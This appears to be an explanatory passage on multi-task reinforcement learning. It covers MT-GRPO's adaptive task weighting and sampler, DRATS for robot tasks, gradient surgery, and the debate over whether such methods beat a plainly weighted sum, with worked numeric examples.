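
Multi-Task GRPO, or MT-GRPO, which Ramesh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adjusts both the intended share of each task and the sampling needed to achieve it. It starts from a constraint. Training should maximise the average reward over *K* tasks, but no two tasks may differ in reward by more than ε:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} J_k(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert J_k(\theta) - J_j(\theta)\rvert \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } j, k$$

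Here J_k is the policy's expected reward on task *k*. A large ε gives ordinary training on the average reward, and ε = 0 requires the same expected reward on every task.

Ramesh and colleagues replace this with a max–min problem that is easier to train on:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{z} \; \sum_k z_k J_k(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\Omega(z), \qquad \Omega(z) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left\lvert z_k - \frac{1}{K}\right\rvert$$

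The task weights z are nonnegative and sum to 1. For any given policy, the inner problem is to find the weights that minimize the total, which shifts weight toward tasks with low rewards. Ω measures how much weight has moved away from an equal split, and ε is the penalty per unit of weight moved. Moving weight between two tasks therefore lowers the total only if their rewards differ by more than ε.

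If three tasks have rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and ε is 0.5, only the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 exceeds ε, so all of the best task's weight moves to the worst, and the weights become 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If ε is zero, the worst task gets all the weight. The new problem is also looser than the original constraint, because it penalises large gaps without forbidding them.

MT-GRPO moves the weights gradually instead of solving for them at every step. It gives each task a score ξ_k and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which divides each e^ξ by their sum. In the strict version, with ε = 0, each update changes the scores by

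$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\Big(J_k - \sum_j z_j J_j\Big)$$

where β is the step size. A task whose reward is below the current weighted average gets a higher score. With equal starting weights and a step size of 5, the three tasks change as follows. The weighted average is 0.433.

| Reward | Old weight | Reward minus average | Change in score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | +0.37 | −0.61 | 0.16 |
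| 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.03 | +0.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | +0.56 | 0.52 |

The middle task's score rises slightly, but its weight falls because the worst task's score rises more. This step size is only for illustration. Ramesh and colleagues used a standard optimiser with a much smaller step in their experiments.

Earlier task-weighting methods based the weights on each task's training loss. Under GRPO, a task the model always fails can have the same loss as one it always solves, so MT-GRPO bases the weights on rewards instead.

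### When the worst task takes everything

If the three rewards stayed the same, the worst task would have 70% of the weight after a second update and 91% after a fifth. In training with ε = 0, Ramesh and colleagues saw the weight on the current worst task rise quickly toward 1 and stay there until another task became worse. The number puzzle Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps. The correction had again left a task neglected, but this time it was one the model found easy.

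The task with the lowest reward isn't necessarily the one where more training would achieve most. MT-GRPO therefore also measures whether each task is improving. It replaces the reward in the update with

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where I_k is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest update, and λ sets how much the level of reward counts compared with the change. Tasks with low *s* gain weight. Suppose λ is 0.2, and the task with a reward of 0.1 has just improved by 0.1 while the other two have stalled. Their values of *s*, from the highest reward to the lowest, are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.12. The middle task now gains the most weight, because the worst one is already improving.

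Ramesh and colleagues also tried pulling the weights toward an equal split. This prevented the collapse, but with nine tasks it helped the worst task less than the improvement signal did. A pull strong enough to keep the weights stable mostly helped the easy and medium tasks.

The weights then have to survive the loss of zero-gradient prompts. MT-GRPO's sampler first uses the weights to draw a target number of useful prompts for each task. It generates three times as many prompts as the batch needs and raises each task's share by a factor of

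$$m_k = \min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\rho_k},\; 5\right\}$$

where ρ_k is the fraction of the task's recent prompts that had no gradient. For the puzzles in the earlier example, the factor is 5, and for the other two tasks it is 1.25, which gives the required 80% share. After discarding the zero-gradient prompts, the program samples again for any task below its target, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Without this sampler, a task's share of the useful prompts could differ greatly from its intended weight. In one run, the ARC task, in which the model has to infer a rule from three examples, had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts.

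### A task that cannot be learned

None of these experiments included a task that the model couldn't learn at all. Such a task would have a reward of zero and never improve, so its *s* would be zero. Any task that earned some reward and wasn't getting worse would have a higher *s*, so the improvement signal would keep adding weight to the impossible task, as it does to help a stalled one.

The sampler would use a lot of computation on an impossible task. In the three-task experiment, a batch held 32 prompts, the model made 72 attempts at each prompt, and the sampler could run ten extra rounds of 96 prompts. An impossible task could therefore use up to 960 extra prompts at every step, or about 69,000 attempts, without changing the model. If that task had most of the weight, the other tasks would supply only a few useful prompts per batch.

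Giving priority to tasks with fast recent progress would avoid this trap, but it would give too little training to tasks that need a lot of practice before they yield any reward, because they show no progress at first. No rule based only on past rewards can reliably tell an impossible task from one that needs more practice. A designer can still limit the damage by setting a minimum and maximum share of training for each task, as Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2024) did for robot tasks in *Shared-unique Features and Task-aware Prioritized Sampling on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*.

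### How much Multi-Task GRPO helped

Ramesh and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on medium-difficulty versions of Countdown, ARC and Zebra, a type of logic puzzle. They compared their method, MT-GRPO, with ordinary GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that discards zero-gradient prompts and samples replacements without controlling which task they come from. They also tested each part of MT-GRPO separately.

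| Method | Accuracy on worst task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Adaptive weights without the sampler | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method, with λ at 0.25, reached 58.8% on the worst task, about 28 points more than GRPO and 6 more than DAPO. It also had a higher average than the methods it was competing with. But the sampler alone, with no adaptive weights, accounts for about 24 of the 28 points. Most of the gain on these tasks came from giving every task its intended share of useful prompts, and relatively little from favouring the weakest. Adaptive weights without the sampler cost eight points of average accuracy. (MT-GRPO and DAPO also loosen a limit on how far an update can raise an answer's probability, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole gain over GRPO.)

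MT-GRPO has to sample extra prompts, and its steps took about 10% longer than DAPO's. After 80 hours, a version with λ set to 0.2 still scored higher, with 53.6% on the worst task and 60.6% on average, compared with 43.2% and 59.4% for DAPO.

The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of the same three tasks, making nine in all. With λ at 1.2, MT-GRPO scored 46.3% on the worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. This time, raising λ improved the worst task but lowered the average. Smaller values of λ raised scores on the hard tasks but lowered them on the easy ones. Training on one family of puzzles after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, and the model began to get worse at the earlier families.

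A 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results on a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions. Worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with MT-GRPO. Larger values of λ again lowered average accuracy somewhat. The best λ for the worst task ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 across these experiments, so a developer would have to tune it for each new mixture.

### Practising what is furthest from solved

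Corrado and colleagues' own method, called DRATS, applies a similar idea to simulated robots. For each task, it compares the agent's average return with a reference return, ideally the best achievable, and calls the shortfall the *return gap*. It scales the gap so that random play scores 1 and the reference scores 0. The sampling probabilities then move toward

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}}$$

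where g_i is the gap on task *i* and η controls how strongly the agent concentrates on large gaps. A minimum probability keeps every task in the mixture, which also helps to prevent forgetting.

In Corrado and colleagues' tests on six simulated bodies, only DRATS learned to control both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It spent 40% to 70% of its early practice on the ant, while the other methods spent about 30% or less and made no progress on it. DRATS also had the highest average return in the 10-task and 50-task versions of Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The gains came from the worst-performing tasks, such as taking an object apart, which got two to three times as much practice in the 50-task version as under the other methods.

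Favouring tasks with fast recent progress did no better than equal sampling on the 50 tasks. It also slowed learning on the humanoid, whose return rose too gradually for the method to give it much practice. When another method switched abruptly from solved tasks to hard ones, the agent's performance on a solved task would collapse, and it would have to learn the task again.

How much practice an impossible task gets depends on the reference return. For the robot arm, Corrado and colleagues set this return at the theoretical maximum until the agent succeeded more than half the time. If nine of ten tasks were solved and the last was impossible, the formula with their setting of η = 8 would give the impossible task 99.7% of the practice, and the minimum for the other tasks would reduce this to 77.5%. In the 50-task version, with η = 3, one impossible task would get 29% if all the others were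 solved.

For the six bodies, Corrado and colleagues used the best return seen so far as the reference. An impossible task then soon has a small gap to the reference and gets little practice, but so does a learnable task on which the agent is stuck. They acknowledge that tasks that could still improve can therefore get too little practice.

### Gradient surgery and the plain sum

Changing the sampling doesn't remove conflicts between gradients. *Gradient surgery*, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced under the name PCGrad, alters the gradients directly. If two tasks' gradients have a negative cosine, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

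$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and does the same for g₂. It then adds the results. Take a network with two parameters and gradients of (4, 0) and (−1, 1). The corrected gradients are (2, 2) and (0, 1).

| Method | Step | Effect on first task | Effect on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Gradient surgery | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |

With gradient surgery, the first task improves more slowly, and the second improves instead of getting worse. But gradient surgery can't help a task that the model always fails, because that task has no gradient and so there is no conflict to correct.

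The corrected step, (2, 3), is also 1.25 times the first original gradient plus 3 times the second. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad's step is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, so PCGrad amounts to choosing new task weights at every step. Could a designer do as well with ordinary weights and a careful set-up?

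Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with a plain, equally weighted sum of the tasks' losses. For the robot arm, they combined the plain sum with standard techniques from single-task training, including better reward normalisation, a larger store of past experience and a penalty on large parameters. None of the other methods did significantly better than the plain sum on either 10 or 50 tasks. Training on the 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the other methods had looked good partly because they reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

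Imbalance may still be harmful. Normalising rewards is itself a remedy for differences in scale between tasks, much as PopArt was in the Atari experiments. Kurin and colleagues also compared average success rates on the robot tasks, and an average can hide a task that never improves. They accept that the plain sum may do worse in some settings.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, avoided the problem with averages by plotting two tasks against each other. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10% to 90%. The results formed a curve of possible trade-offs. Every multi-task optimization method they tried gave a result on that curve, so a fixed sampling ratio could match each one. In most runs, the weights these methods chose barely changed during training.

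Computing separate gradients for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues used the same time to train a deeper network, it did better on both languages. They also found that results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds. A new method can therefore seem better than the plain sum just because its inventors tested a good learning rate for the new method and a poor one for the sum.

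### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers in supervised learning have largely accepted this criticism and turned to finding good weights. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) agree that well-chosen fixed weights can match or beat complex methods. They found that such weights tend to give the tasks gradients of similar length, and used this and other measurements to choose weights without a compute-intensive search.

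Robotics papers still report gains from special methods. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) describes a gradient method that succeeded 89% of the time on Meta-World's ten tasks, ahead of PCGrad and several others. Separate agents, one per task, averaged 90%. But in Lin and colleagues' experiments, separate agents trained with the same basic algorithm averaged 80.6%. Their version of the benchmark randomized the objects' starting positions, which may explain some of the difference. Baselines this different make it risky to compare methods across papers.

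Network size also matters. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) examined whether extra parameters explain recent progress on Meta-World. According to Corrado and colleagues, it found that simply enlarging the network improved performance significantly. This fits Xin and colleagues' result with deeper translation models.

Researchers disagree about whether tasks conflict much when language models are trained. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found conflicts between chat and mathematics during mixed reinforcement learning. The frequency and severity of these conflicts varied widely between parts of the network, so the proposed method applies gradient surgery to each part separately.

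Zhu, Jin and colleagues found almost no overlap in their experiments between the changes that different tasks make, and they offer a reason to expect little conflict under GRPO. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so whatever the gradients of all the attempts have in common cancels out, which does not happen in supervised learning. Only the differences between better and worse attempts remain, and these are less likely to overlap with another task's.

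Both findings may be right, because gradients that agree in one part of a network and conflict in another can have an overall cosine similarity near zero.

MT-GRPO and DRATS haven't yet been compared with a fixed but carefully tuned set of unequal task shares, the test that Xin and colleagues applied to older methods. For MT-GRPO, the sampler with equal shares came within about four points of the full method on the worst of three tasks, so a slightly uneven fixed mixture might close the gap. An adaptive method could still be worth using if it found good shares in one run, since testing many fixed mixtures takes many runs. The argument for discarding prompts that produce no gradient and replacing them task by task is stronger, because tuning the weights can't make those prompts produce one.

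### Does balanced training teach an agent to share a budget?

There seems to be no direct test of whether balancing tasks in training also helps an agent divide its effort during a run. MT-GRPO's design gives reason to doubt that it would. A program outside the model sets how much practice each task gets. The model gets one problem at a time, with a separate limit of 4,096 tokens for each answer, so it doesn't practice dividing one budget among several tasks.

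Better skills could still help indirectly, because an agent that has become good at a task it used to neglect may finish it sooner and have more of its budget left. But the agent that spent all ten actions on one programming problem wasn't held back by a lack of skill.

Applying the same rule within a run could make things worse. An agent that always worked on whatever was furthest from solved would stay with the hardest problem and leave easier ones unopened. In training, extra practice on a hard task can help later because the network keeps what it has learned, but in a contest with a fixed budget, actions spent on a problem that remains unsolved add nothing to the score.

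A direct test would train one copy of a model with ordinary GRPO and another with MT-GRPO. Researchers would measure how well each copy solves individual problems at different budgets, then give it several problems with one shared budget. If the MT-GRPO copy solved more problems only because it was better at each one, both copies would still fall equally short of their own best allocations. A third copy, trained on sets of problems with a shared budget and rewarded for the total solved, would show whether agents can learn to allocate effort.
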